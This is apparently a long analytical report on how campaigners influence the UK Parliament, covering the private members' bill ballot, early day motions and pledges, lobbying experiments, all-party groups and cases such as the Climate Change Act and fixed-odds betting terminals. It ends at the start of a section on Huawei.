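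Many of the successful bills came from government departments, which draft some bills and offer them to MPs who have done well in the ballot. These "handout bills" give the MP something that will probably pass, and let the government make a minor change it has no time to make itself. The institute doesn't count handout bills, so its figures can't show what share of the 110 Acts began in a department. But nearly all 110 must have had at least the government's consent, because ministers can easily block a bill. The clearest exceptions are the two Brexit Acts of 2019.

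In the 1960s, 172 private members' bills became law, including those that legalised abortion, suspended the death penalty and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales. Only 71 did under the 1997–2010 Labour government. Most of the recent Acts deal with narrow or technical matters. Brazier and Fox, cited by the institute, link the decline in major social reforms by this route to governments' greater willingness to hold free votes in government time.

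The 2024–26 session followed this pattern. By 6 January 2026, four private members' bills from the Commons had become law, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Two concerned dogs and other animals, one absent voting in Scotland and Wales, and one indemnities in the space industry. Another received Royal Assent later that month and one more in March, according to UK Parliament's records. At least six had therefore become law before the session ended on 29 April, the date given by Vaz (2026).

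A coalition can improve its odds in the private members' bill ballot by entering many members. In the 2019–21 session, 395 MPs entered for the 20 places, according to PoliticsHome, so each had about a 5 per cent chance. If 30 of them had agreed to take up the same bill, they would have had about an 80 per cent chance of winning at least one place, and about a 43 per cent chance of winning one in the top seven. Those seven places matter most because the House normally sets aside only seven Fridays for second readings, and only one bill can come first on each. After the draw, the winner would have to keep to the agreement despite likely offers of other bills from charities, colleagues and the government, which has its own list of handout bills.

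### What the lotteries measure

Canada has drawn lots to set the order of private members' business since 2004. Members near the top of the list get to propose a bill or a motion, and the parliament ends before those near the bottom have a turn. *A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success* (Loewen, Koop and colleagues, 2014) compared how the two groups did at the next election. Among members of the governing party, those who got to propose gained an extra 2.7 percentage points of the vote.

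That result did not hold up when Sevi and Green added four more parliaments to the original two. *Legislative reciprocity* (Sevi and Green 2025) cites this earlier work and describes the electoral effects as muted. Across all six parliaments, winning the draw added about 0.6 percentage points to a member's vote share, or 300 votes in a district where 50,000 people vote. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.6, so the true effect may be zero. Members of the governing party gained no more than anyone else, although the House adopted 63 per cent of their proposals and only 23 per cent of the opposition's. Voters apparently give little reward for getting a bill passed.

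Sevi and Green then used the draw to study how MPs support each other. After a Canadian bill's first reading, other MPs can add their names as joint seconders, and 43 per cent of private members' bills since 2004 have attracted at least one. If MPs trade favours, those with good places in the draw should second more of their colleagues' bills, hoping for support in return. Those who had the chance to collect seconders in one parliament should also second more bills in the next. Sevi and Green found only a weak pattern of the first kind and barely any of the second. They conclude that, on current evidence, MPs mostly support the bills of people who are already like them.

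Morden (2022) found that jointly seconded bills were significantly more likely to become law. This may be because more promising bills attract more seconders. The draw that decides who may propose a bill doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't determine which bills attract support.

In *Luck of the Draw?*, Williams and Indridason (2014) studied New Zealand's ballot for members' bills. They argue that a bill can help its sponsor with voters and also show the sponsor's party that he or she is competent. The party's opinion matters because some New Zealand members owe their seats to their place on its list. Bowler (2010) looked at whether British MPs who proposed more bills won more votes, but more energetic MPs might do both. He did not use Britain's ballot, which would allow comparisons similar to those in New Zealand.

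We therefore learn from the draws what a chance to legislate does for the member, but very little about its effect on policy. The political scientist Kelly Blidook describes private members' business as arguably the most effective way for a Canadian MP to take a position on policy without the party deciding its content. He also found that in one parliament more than 70 per cent of the MPs who proposed such bills advertised them on their websites. Taking a position and advertising it are forms of attention, the lowest of the five levels of effect, and neither finding comes from comparing winners and losers of the draw.

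The small effect on votes still matters to a coalition looking for a sponsor. If a slot wins an MP so few votes at the next election, the MP probably gives up little support by using it for an obscure technical bill instead of a popular one.

### Applying the averages to technology

The Identity Cards Bill of 2005–06 was the most concerned with a new technology of the 12 bills in the amendment study. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats wanted to make the scheme voluntary. Some Labour backbenchers were uneasy too, partly because their manifesto had promised this. Peers insisted on their amendments in four rounds, and the government retreated. A separate case study, which Russell cites, found that more than half of the government's substantive amendments to the bill responded to concerns that other members had raised, mostly in the Lords. So members had at least as much influence on this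 bill as on an ordinary one.

Other bills about computers may not follow the same pattern. Both opposition front benches opposed compulsory identity cards on civil liberties grounds, and the manifesto gave Labour rebels an easy justification. A proposal to make AI developers test their models may have neither advantage. One bill is also too few to estimate how often these coalitions change technology policy, and the amendment study ends in 2012, before Parliament had considered any law on frontier AI.

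The success rates also count small and large changes equally. If a coalition asks for a licensing system for AI developers and gets a duty to publish a report, a coder may record that the strand contributed to a change. The 20 and 33 per cent rates for cross-party strands therefore probably overstate the chance of winning an ambitious demand. The record of Lords defeats is more encouraging, since peers did better on major questions. But it covers only proposals that had already won a vote, so it is more relevant to the recent defeats on data law than to a campaign that has not yet found a bill to amend.

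For such a campaign, the table of private members' bills is the better guide. A bill on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability, would start with a 38 per cent chance of passing if it came from the ballot and about 2 per cent or less by any other route. Even 38 per cent is too high, because it includes handout bills and many minor measures that ministers had no reason to stop. The space industry Act shows that a bill about technology can pass. A bill to restrict the world's most valuable companies would also need the government's consent, which the government would have much more reason to refuse.

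## What signatures are worth: motions, pledges and open letters

A campaign that has no bill to amend can still collect MPs' signatures. MPs sign motions, pledges and letters on almost every subject, and campaigners report the totals as progress. These totals are informative if signatories later vote in line with what they signed, or if causes with many signatures tend to become law.

### Who signs early day motions

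Researchers who want to know what MPs think often study early day motions (EDMs), because the whips leave MPs free to sign them or not. Kellermann (2012), in *Estimating Ideal Points in the British House of Commons*, used EDMs to estimate MPs' political positions. Votes are a poor guide to those positions, since most MPs vote with their party and opposition parties often vote tactically.

Signatures seem to reflect real divisions. The statisticians Dan Bailey and Guy Nason measured how consistently members of each party signed the same motions in the 2005–06 session. Labour, then in government, was generally less united than the other main parties, and its unity fell further in March 2006, when many of its backbenchers rebelled over an education bill. Conservative unity fell sharply during the leadership contest of November 2005 and then recovered. However, the study covers only one session,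 and it is easy to find a political event to match a dip in a graph.

A single MP's motions are weaker evidence of conviction, because MPs can also use them to reach voters. Kellermann found in *Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons* (2013) that MPs in competitive seats introduce more early day motions than those in safe ones, and that the gap had widened over the previous 20 years. MPs who introduced more motions also did better at elections.

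According to *The logic of parliamentary action*, MPs who supported leaving the European Union but represented areas that had voted to remain introduced more early day motions after the 2016 referendum, but were still more likely to lose their seats in 2017. MPs who supported remaining but represented Leave areas voted with their constituents when the Commons decided whether to begin leaving. They introduced no more motions than before and did not lose their seats unusually often. Perhaps MPs turn to motions when they are unwilling to vote as their constituents want.

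A missing name is even harder to interpret. An MP who refuses to sign any early day motions (EDMs), a position Derek Twigg sets out in *Why I don't sign EDMs*, might strongly support a campaign and never appear among its signatories.

Motions with very large numbers of signatures have also become rarer. In The House's *The Professor Will See You Now*, the political scientist Philip Cowley counts 59,000 EDMs since 1989. Between 1989 and 2019, 452 attracted more than 200 signatures, about 15 a year. None did in the parliament elected in 2019, and none of the 3,000 or so in the following session had done so when Cowley wrote. He isn't sure why. A campaign that gets 100 names today has therefore done better, relative to its rivals, than one that got 100 in 2005. The record is 503, for a 2001–02 motion that urged India and Pakistan to settle their differences peacefully and did not commit the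 British government to any action.

### Whether members vote as they signed

The House of Commons almost never votes on an early day motion (EDM), so an MP who signs one can rarely be caught breaking a promise. American legislators can be, because they may later have to vote on bills they have cosponsored. *Commitment and Consequences* (Bernhard and Sulkin, 2013) examined every cosponsorship in the US House of Representatives between 1989 and 2005. The results were consistent with its predictions that members would rarely break these commitments and that colleagues would punish those who did by withholding support from their bills.

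Cosponsors occasionally vote against their own bill in large numbers, as they did with the USA Freedom Act, a bill to limit intelligence agencies' bulk collection of phone records. The House passed it in May 2014 by 303 votes to 121, but 76 of its 152 cosponsors voted against it, making up more than half of the opposition. Kirkland and Harden (2016) studied such reversals in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, using votes from 46 state chambers. Members were most likely to turn against a bill they had cosponsored when their constituents and party leaders wanted different things, especially if they belonged to a majority party with a lot of control over the agenda. Sometimes the leaders had weakened the bill before the vote, so a member who voted against it may have been more faithful to the original than one who voted for it.

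A British government has more control over the agenda than most American majority parties, so its backbenchers should be especially likely to abandon what they signed. The best-known British case involved a much firmer commitment than an EDM. Before the 2010 election, the National Union of Students asked candidates to pledge to vote against any increase in university tuition fees. Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, signed, as did many of his party's candidates. The party then entered a coalition with the Conservatives, and that government proposed raising the maximum fee in England to £9,000 a year.

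In December 2010 the Commons approved the increase in tuition fees by 323 votes to 302. Only 21 of the 57 Liberal Democrat MPs voted against it, while more, including Clegg, voted for it. If 11 of those supporters had voted against it, the government would have lost. The pledge was public and specified exactly how to vote, but its signatories made it in opposition, when keeping it would have been easy. By December some were ministers who would have had to resign to keep it.

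Signatures from a government's own backbenchers can be worth more, even if the signatories never rebel. The 126 Labour MPs who signed the amendment to the 2025 welfare bill won large concessions. *Rebel Rebel* counts only 73 Labour MPs who voted against the whip in the 2024–26 session, 25 of them just once or twice, so at least 53 of the 126 signatories never did.

### Experiments with briefings and lobbying

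Campaigns usually get signatures by briefing members, and the best evidence on whether this works comes from experiments in American state legislatures. For *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) worked with a staff member of a Veterans Caucus, a body similar to an all-party group. The staff member offered 76 legislators a private briefing on four bills each, which Zelizer chose at random from a list of 16. All 76 accepted. The briefings covered the problem, the cost and the proposed legal changes, and the caucus did not endorse any of the bills.

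Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills on which they had been briefed and 8.1 per cent of the others, an increase of about two-thirds from a low base. The briefings covered 304 pairings of a legislator with a bill, and 41 of these ended in a signature. About 25 would have done so anyway, so the meetings produced roughly 16 additional signatures, or one for every five legislators.

The effect was concentrated among legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same bills as the sponsor, although this pattern was clear on only one of Zelizer's two measures. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying mainly helps allies do more. The briefings could also reduce support. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and legislators briefed on it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. Zelizer warns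 against generalising from this bill, because he singled it out after the experiment. It was the only one of the 16 bills to receive any votes against, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a new signature leads to a new vote.

Legislators also influenced each other. Most shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, so Zelizer could compare those whose officemates had received research on a bill with those whose officemates had not. The effect on officemates was 80 per cent as large as the effect on the legislators who received the research (Zelizer 2019, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*). The effect on recipients appeared around the eighth or ninth week of a 14-week session and the effect on officemates in the tenth week or later, as if legislators had waited to see what their colleagues signed.

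Experiments before Zelizer's study had found little influence between legislators. One used the random allocation of offices in Congress, where neighbours may have no reason to trust each other. The legislators in Zelizer's study had largely chosen their officemates, who were often friends from the same party. A signature campaign may therefore gain more from a member who is willing to persuade friends than from one who only signs.

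Outside lobbyists did much worse. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. The first again used veterans' bills, with 81 legislators. This time a caucus staff member briefed some legislators, and a citizen advocate gave the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of bills without a briefing, 13.5 per cent after a briefing from the advocate and 26.7 per cent after one from the staff member.

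Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust neutral staff more than advocates, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for that. By chance, the staff member got more of the bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this, the staff member's effect fell from ten points to four, with a standard error of 3.1, and the advocate's was minus 1.2, with a standard error of 2.1. Neither effect is clearly different from zero. Most of the evidence for the staff member's influence comes from the earlier experiment.

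In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges and universities sent information about education funding to about 200 legislators at a time, mostly by email. The researchers counted how many legislators then tweeted their support. Hardly any did, whether or not they had received the information. In the second experiment, there were three endorsements in the group that received it and six in the group that didn't. With so few endorsements, the experiments could have missed a small effect. They also began when the content of the bills was mostly settled, and Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are still drafting.

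The results on signing are more useful for Westminster than any guess about votes. An MP can sign a letter or an EDM as freely as an American legislator can cosponsor a bill, and MPs also take advice from friends. But veterans' bills were popular with both parties, and the legislature in Zelizer's briefing experiment had no veterans' committee or registered veterans' lobbyist, so the briefing supplied information that legislators lacked. An MP deciding how to vote on AI will have instructions from the whips and plenty of material from companies. Briefings might raise the number of signatures as much as they did in the experiments without changing the number of MPs who rebel.

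### When a majority has signed

US House bills sponsored by a majority of members were about six times as likely to become law as bills overall between 1999 and 2016, but most still failed. First Branch Forecast's *Do 218 Co-Sponsors Make a Difference?* (2018) found 450 bills from that period with at least 218 sponsors, the number needed for a majority. Of these, 22 per cent became law, compared with 3.5 per cent of all House bills.

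Many of the successes were trivial. About a third of the 450 bills concerned things like medals, commemorative coins and the names of buildings, and 63 per cent of those became law or at least reached the Senate. Of the 307 bills that would have changed policy, 28 per cent got that far, and 198 never got beyond introduction. House leaders decide which bills reach a vote, much as the British government does, and a majority of signatures did not oblige them to hold one. As with jointly seconded bills in Canada, the more promising bills may also have attracted more names.

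### The Big Ask

The most successful British campaign of this kind began in 2005, when the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked MPs to support a law requiring the country to cut its carbon dioxide emissions every year. By November 2006, 412 MPs had signed an early day motion for it, 64 per cent of the House and a majority of every party, according to Carter and Childs in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. That month the government announced a bill, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. Childs helped run the campaign for Friends of the Earth, so the article is partly a participant's account, though it also draws on interviews with officials and politicians.

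The Big Ask campaign worked mainly through constituents. About 200 postcards from local people seemed enough to persuade an MP to sign, so local groups spread their efforts across as many constituencies as possible. This is consistent with an American experiment, cited by Camp and colleagues, that found some evidence that phone calls from constituents persuaded legislators but none that a call from an interest group did.

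The signatures did not change the government's position at first. More than 200 MPs had signed by July 2005, seven weeks after the launch, and about 300 by the following May. Labour had a majority of 66, so 34 rebels voting with a united opposition could have defeated the government. Far more Labour MPs than that eventually signed, but they had no bill to vote on, and ministers kept saying a new law was unnecessary.

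Meanwhile, the Conservative Party had changed. David Cameron became its leader in December 2005 and used the environment to improve its image. On 1 September 2006, when the EDM had 380 names, he appeared alongside the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. The Liberal Democrats' environment spokesperson backed one the same day. The Labour government was still resisting then, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*. Within six weeks the environment secretary, David Miliband, told parliament that the government would legislate. He had said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea."

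This timing makes party competition a more likely immediate cause than the signatures. The publication of the Stern review, a government-commissioned report on the economics of climate change, can't explain the original decision because it came on 30 October, more than two weeks after Miliband's announcement. Ministers may have known what was coming in the review, though, and it probably strengthened the case for including the bill in the next legislative programme.

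The campaign still deserves a lot of credit, because it supplied the proposal the parties were competing over. Friends of the Earth had lobbied people close to Cameron, and Miliband asked an adviser to examine its plan before Cameron endorsed it. The department also recruited Bryony Worthington, who had come up with the idea at Friends of the Earth, to help draft the bill. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, also attribute the change to campaigners who connected a solution to a problem at a favourable political moment. Jacobs was an adviser to the chancellor, Gordon Brown, at the time.

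Friends of the Earth had used largely the same methods in earlier campaigns for laws on home energy and road traffic, with much less success. It learned from them to ask for annual targets and to seek a government bill instead of a private member's bill. The later campaign also benefited from something it could not have planned for, a Conservative leader who wanted to look green.

The government rejected the campaign's central demand for legally binding annual targets, which Miliband called "silly", and set limits for five-year periods instead. Campaigners did better on the long-term target. The draft bill required a 60 per cent cut in emissions by 2050. In June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs, easily enough to defeat the government, called for an 80 per cent cut and for the inclusion of aviation and shipping. Ministers accepted both demands in October, but the new Committee on Climate Change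 had just recommended them, so the pressure did not come only from MPs. The Commons then approved the bill by 463 votes to three.

The agreement between the parties has since broken down. BusinessGreen's *The Climate Change Act* reports that in November 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, told all prospective Conservative MPs to sign a covenant that includes a commitment to repeal the Act. A pledge like this tests loyalty to the leader, unlike a cross-party motion, which backbenchers sign voluntarily.

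### Campaigns with fewer names

A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, co-written by lgonza, compares British signature campaigns and gives totals for the Big Ask and two of the other campaigns below. Its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, the organisation behind a statement on AI that MPs have signed, and they wanted to know how that statement compared with other campaigns.

| Campaign | Names | Time taken | What followed |
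|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 18 months | Government bill, then an Act in 2008 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Referendum promised in 2013 and held in 2016 |
| Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | About 5½ years | No Act |
| Report on Openreach | 121 MPs | One report, January 2016 | Legal separation in place of a forced sale |

The Climate and Nature Bill would have set stricter duties on emissions and wildlife. Its campaign, Zero Hour, had the support of 192 MPs, more than twice as many as the People's Pledge, and the bill won a place in the private members' ballot. In January 2025, however, MPs voted by 120 to seven to adjourn the second reading debate. The bill had more support than the seven votes suggest, because its sponsor, Roz Savage, had chosen to negotiate with ministers instead of forcing a decision. But the 192 MPs' support had not given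 her enough leverage to insist on a decision.

Slow campaigns also lose supporting MPs at elections. The Conservative Environment Network took 15 years to build a group of more than 130 MPs, and the 2024 election cut it to 49.

The People's Pledge, launched in March 2011, called for a referendum on membership of the European Union. It had fewer names than the other campaigns in the table, but many Conservative MPs were prepared to vote for a referendum. In October 2011, 81 of them defied the whip to support a motion for one. The motion lost by 483 votes to 111, because Labour and the Liberal Democrats opposed it too. In January 2013, Cameron, by then prime minister, nevertheless promised a referendum if his party won the next election.

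The pledge was probably a minor cause of Cameron's decision to offer a referendum. lgonza and a co-author note that 61 per cent of the public already wanted one before the campaign began, and Cameron was also losing voters to the UK Independence Party. The revolt is a more likely cause than the pledge, since it showed him how many of his own MPs would defy him on the subject.

The closest technology case is a report on slow broadband that 121 MPs from several parties backed in January 2016. They wanted BT, the former state telephone monopoly, to be forced to sell Openreach, the division that runs most of the country's telephone and broadband lines. The decision was mainly up to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which a month later demanded more independence for Openreach but did not require a sale. In March 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company that BT would still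 own.

The MPs had asked for more than this compromise, and it is doubtful that they caused even that. Ofcom had begun its review in 2015 and was considering a forced sale before the MPs' report appeared, while BT's competitors were lobbying hard for one. The MPs also had no vote they could use to threaten Ofcom.

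## What studies of all-party groups show

Many campaigns are based in an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), which can keep meeting and publishing on a subject for years after a motion has lapsed. Each group must declare its outside support in a public register, so researchers know a good deal about who funds the groups, but they know much less about whether the groups change policy.

### Growth and outside support

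The number of groups grew about fivefold between 1986 and 2023, then fell. The table combines counts from Thomas's *A helping hand?*, Gul and Kippin's *The UK's All Party Parliamentary Group on Kurdistan* (2025), King's College London, and mySociety's *New on TheyWorkForYou* (2025).

| Date | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 148 |
| 1996 | 242 |
| 2006 | 442 |
| Before the 2010 election | 592 |
| May 2017 | 631 |
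| 2023 | 744 |
| May 2024 | 543 |
| October 2025 | 441 |

To find out whether outside organisations were driving the growth, Thomas compared the support that groups declared in the last registers before the 2001 and 2017 elections. The share of groups receiving help in kind, such as staff time, rose from half to two-thirds, and the value of cash support more than doubled. Companies and business associations gave 81 per cent of the money in 2001 but only 53 per cent in 2017, when charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) gave 42 per cent.

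Thomas concludes that outside support, especially from charities and NGOs, contributed to the expansion, and thinks that worries about corporate influence may be somewhat misplaced. The organisation that acts as a group's secretariat can suggest whom members should meet and what their reports should recommend. In 2017, 53 per cent of these organisations were charities or NGOs, and 18 per cent were companies or business associations. But the share of charities and NGOs had been 56 per cent in 2001, so their role grew in money and in the number of groups they ran. Comparing two registers 16 years apart also cannot show whether the organisations created the groups or MPs created them and then looked for help.

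All-party groups receive modest outside support. Thomas cites an estimate of nearly £6m a year in total, or less than £10,000 per group. He also writes that pressure from groups has contributed to policy changes on cycling, tobacco, fuel duty and antisemitism, but his data cover only money and staffing and do not test this claim.

### Drug companies and health groups

*Money in politics*, a narrower study by Rickard and Ozieranski, examined drug industry funding of 146 groups on health topics, using 6,628 entries from the register. Outside donors had given these groups about £7.3m. Between 2012 and 2018, 35 drug companies gave £1.2m of this to 16 groups, and more than half of the companies' money went to two of them, the groups on health and on cancer.

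The other 130 groups received nothing directly from drug companies, but some may have received money indirectly. Fifty groups received almost £1m from 57 patient organisations, and drug companies had given those organisations nearly £28m. Most of the patient organisations acted as secretariats. Rickard and Ozieranski leave open whether the money led them to represent the industry's interests. A patient charity may want the same new cancer drug as its manufacturer whether or not the manufacturer funds the charity.

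The direct payments average about £5,000 a year per company over seven years. This is almost nothing for a large drug company, so even a slight effect on drug pricing would repay it many times over. Equally, the companies may have got very little for it. Rickard and Ozieranski measured money and did not try to measure influence on policy, which they say nobody can currently determine. They propose that each group file a yearly account of its activities and any effect on legislation. The groups would be reporting on themselves, but researchers could at least compare what each group had asked for with later bills.

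### A close study of one group

Gul and Kippin studied the activities of one group, on the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, founded in 2007, using parliamentary records, the group's own reports and its social media. They describe the group as a forum where members agree a position and a venue that outsiders try to influence. It also lobbies ministers and serves as a base for policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time on a proposal in the hope of a later chance to get it adopted. The main one was the group's secretary, Gary Kent, who has driven its work since it began. Oil companies working in the region paid the secretariat more than £34,000 in 2015 and 2016, and Kent has worked unpaid since the press reported on the funding.

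The group has taken more than 50 MPs to the region. In February 2013 it secured a debate in which the Commons recognised Saddam Hussein's killing of Kurds as genocide. The debate drew attention to the issue, but the government did not adopt that position, saying that it was not its role to settle a complex legal question. Gul and Kippin also credit the group with persuading the Labour government to send an official trade mission in 2010. That would be a change in what the government did, but they appear to rely on the group's own report for this claim.

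This is the only one of these studies that looks for policy effects, and its method cannot separate the group's influence from other causes. Gul and Kippin find it hard to imagine an all-party group ever being decisive in a major policy change. But Kippin's earlier work credits the group on building societies with prompting a change in how the government regulated building societies.

### Who belongs, and who answers questions

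Parliament publishes the names of each group's officers but not its other members. To find out who those members are, the civic technology charity mySociety sent a request for information in September 2024 to the 34 groups on the first register after the general election. Its *What have we learned about APPGs?* reports that 18 replied, but only six of those filled in the spreadsheet provided. Of the 34 groups, 13 had no website, and seven of those 13 also did not reply.

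The charity then made a narrower request, which got a better response. By October 2025 it had found membership lists online for 205 groups and asked the other 236 for theirs. Of those 236 groups, 140 supplied a list, two declined and 94 did not answer, although the rules require groups to publish the list or provide it on request.

The lists cover 615 MPs, or 94 per cent of the House. Most of the other 35 are ministers, who are not allowed to join. The average MP belongs to about ten groups, and one belongs to 63. Nobody can be active in 63 groups, so a membership total is even weaker evidence of commitment than a signature on a motion. The lists measure access and interest, and researchers could use them to test whether British MPs who share groups also sign or vote together more often.

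### The new rules

The House of Commons Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) ended an inquiry that began in October 2020. The committee called the groups a valuable part of how Parliament works, but warned of a significant risk that companies or hostile foreign states would use them to gain improper access. It considered banning outside secretariats but found little support for a ban in either House.

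Instead it proposed one set of rules for every group and additional rules for groups with more than £1,500 a year in outside benefits. Every group would have exactly four officers and at least 20 members, publish its income and spending each year, and answer requests for information within 28 days. No MP could be an officer of more than six groups. Groups above the £1,500 threshold would also have to publish an annual report, and their officers would share liability for breaking the additional rules. Foreign governments could no longer provide or pay for a secretariat. In the July 2023 debate on the rules, one supporter said they struck the right balance because they were lighter for groups that take little or no money (Parallel Parliament, *All-party Parliamentary Groups*, 2023).

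Many groups closed after the new rules took effect that October, as *Nearly 300 Parliamentary Lobby Groups Disappear After New Rules on Foreign Funding* reported. The 2024 election then forced the rest to register again. The total has been rising since. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026) recorded 17 groups joining the register and eight leaving between mid-April and mid-May 2026, then another 21 joining and 12 leaving by 29 June. If the total changed little over the winter, there were about 460 groups by the summer.

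In an early test of the rules, the chair of the group on defence technology referred himself to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, who found 43 breaches, according to Beyond the Vote's *Dr Neil Shastri-Hurst* (2025). Almost all concerned checks on who funded the secretariat. The Committee on Standards upheld only one, found significant ambiguities in the rules and promised to review them in 2026 (Beyond the Vote, 2025), but the group had already closed.

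A company can also get around the rules and hide how much it gives by funding the organisation that runs a group instead of the group itself, according to Byline Times' *The Parliamentary Funding Loophole Allowing Murdoch To Dodge Scrutiny* (2025). Others can set up a "policy liaison group", which does much the same work as an APPG but does not have to follow APPG transparency rules.

### Do the groups sell access?

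Critics argue that a company can use a group to buy access to Parliament that it could not easily get by asking. A registered group can book rooms in Parliament and use the word "parliamentary" and the portcullis badge, which make a lobbyist's event look official. Some groups may exist only because a lobbyist wanted them. Gul and Kippin recount that a public affairs company acting for the drinks industry approached the Scottish National Party MP Alison Thewliss about setting one up. The news site openDemocracy traced £13m that it called a "backdoor" to MPs in *Calls for lobbying crackdown after we expose £13m 'backdoor' to MPs*. Chris Bryant, who chaired the Committee on Standards during its inquiry, wrote that lobbying companies saw the groups as "an ideal way of making a quick buck".

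In *MPs should run a mile from groups controlled by lobbyists*, Bryant also defends the groups, giving the example of one he founded on acquired brain injury, which drew up its recommendations after meeting patients, families and practitioners. Government departments and select committees have to cover all of health, so a rare cancer or a particular kind of injury may get little of their attention. A group lets a few members learn the subject properly and keep working on it through several changes of minister. The campaigner Frances Crook accuses many country groups of keeping quiet about unpleasant regimes, but in *MPs and Lords and foreign influence and money* (2026) she still calls all-party groups in general "very useful bodies".

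Both accounts can be true of the same group, because the money usually pays for the staff who gather the expertise. Critics and defenders disagree about whether members would have reached the same view with a different secretariat, and none of these studies tests that. Rickard and Ozieranski worry that members who accept help feel obliged to return it. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbying mostly helps existing allies do more, it mainly distorts which subjects get attention. Causes with a wealthy sponsor get reports and debates that equally worthy causes without one do not. These sponsors include charities. According to Cast From Clay's *Most Funded APPGs*, the best-funded group between 2023 and 2025 was the one on anti-corruption and responsible tax, with £537,000.

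The claim that all-party groups build trust between parties rests mainly on what their members say. The claim is plausible, since MPs from rival parties have few other reasons to spend time working together. But the closest available test, the American study of shared caucuses, found only a small link between sharing a caucus and how members voted.

### Groups on AI and digital policy

The main group on AI dates from 2017. The Big Innovation Centre, a London research organisation, has served as its secretariat, and its sponsors have included the accountancy firms Deloitte, KPMG and PwC. The group invites experts to speak to members and publishes what they say. Interested MPs and peers have learned the basics of AI at these meetings, and some later led debates on AI law.

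Companies with a direct stake in the rules also pay for some newer groups. Google and ARK Data Centres pay the public affairs firm iNHouse Communications to run the data centres group, support valued in the register at about £40,000 for 2026, according to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026). Until June 2026, the contact address for the digital creators group began with "youtube" and was apparently at the same firm. A public affairs firm is also the public contact for a group on open banking and digital payments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Finance and Payments APPG* (2025).

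Some of these groups are fragile. In the same June update, the group on blockchain technologies lost its chair and was left with three officers, one fewer than the rules require. The group on children's online safety changed its chair. A group whose work depends on one or two busy MPs can stop functioning when they move on, although a paid secretariat may keep it going.

It is difficult to trace anything these groups have published on AI into an Act, and none of the studies above does so. The clearest attempt at legislation came from the group on the future of work, whose secretariat was the Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity. In November 2021 the group recommended an "Accountability for Algorithms Act" to make employers assess how automated systems would affect their workers. The government's AI white paper of March 2023 instead asked existing regulators to apply a set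 of principles, without any new law at first. The group's proposal may have influenced later bills from individual members, but that would show only that it got attention, not that it changed the law.

### Fixed-odds betting terminals

An all-party group concerned with gambling helped to change the rules for fixed-odds betting terminals, touch-screen machines in betting shops on which customers could once stake £100 every 20 seconds on games such as roulette. Ministers could lower the maximum stake by regulations, so the campaign did not need a new Act.

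The Labour MP Carolyn Harris chaired an all-party group on fixed-odds betting terminals, and its officers included the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith. The group held an inquiry in 2016 and published a report in January 2017 calling for a maximum stake of £2. Businesses that competed with bookmakers, including the arcade trade body Bacta and the Hippodrome casino, helped to pay for its secretariat. The group was campaigning against a serious harm, but bookmakers objected to this funding with some reason, since the sponsors stood to gain if the campaign succeeded.

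The process began before the report. In 2014, 93 councils led by Newham, in east London, had asked for a £2 limit, and the government had opened a review in October 2016. In October 2017 ministers consulted on a range of limits from £50 down to £2. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, advised in March 2018 that the limit for games like roulette should be £30 or less, and two months later the government chose £2.

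Ministers therefore chose the lowest figure on offer, which the group had also proposed. But Labour had promised the same limit in its 2017 manifesto, churches and councils were campaigning for it, and the minister responsible, Tracey Crouch, was sympathetic. The match is therefore weak evidence of the group's influence, and the group was probably one cause among several.

Its part in deciding the date is much clearer. In the Budget of 29 October 2018 the chancellor, Philip Hammond, announced that the cut would start in October 2019, along with a rise in the tax on online gambling to replace the lost revenue. Crouch had expected the cut in April. Ministers denied this was a delay. The machines were taking about £1.8bn a year from gamblers, so the extra six months could have been worth up to £900m to bookmakers.

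Crouch resigned on 1 November. In her resignation letter she blamed the delay on commitments that others had made to people with registered interests. Her departure gave the campaign a week of press coverage and a former minister who could contradict the government's account.

The group's leaders could also use the Finance Bill, which included the tax rise that ministers had timed to coincide with the stake limit, though not the limit itself. Harris and Duncan Smith gathered support from dozens of MPs, including many Conservatives, for an amendment to bring the change forward to April. The government had lost its majority in 2017 and relied on ten MPs from Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party. Even with their votes, its majority was only about 13, so seven Conservative rebels could have defeated it.

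On 14 November, days before MPs were due to debate the amendment, the government gave way. It moved both the stake cut and the tax rise to April 2019, so the vote never took place. Crouch's resignation was the only other change in the two weeks after the Budget that would explain the retreat, so it is hard to say whether the amendment would have been enough on its own. The two probably worked together, since a minister's resignation is most damaging when her colleagues are about to vote.

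The £2 limit came into force on 1 April 2019 and quickly affected bookmakers. That July, William Hill said it planned to close about 700 shops and blamed the cut. It is less certain how much the cut reduced gambling harm, because some customers could move to other machines or bet online, where the limit did not apply.

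## Two revolts in the House of Commons: Huawei and online safety

The government gave way on betting machines days before its own MPs could vote against it. Conservative backbenchers later put two more Conservative governments under similar pressure over technology. In 2020 they wanted the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's mobile networks, and in 2023 they wanted managers of social media companies to face prison if their companies failed to protect children.

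### A limited role for Huawei

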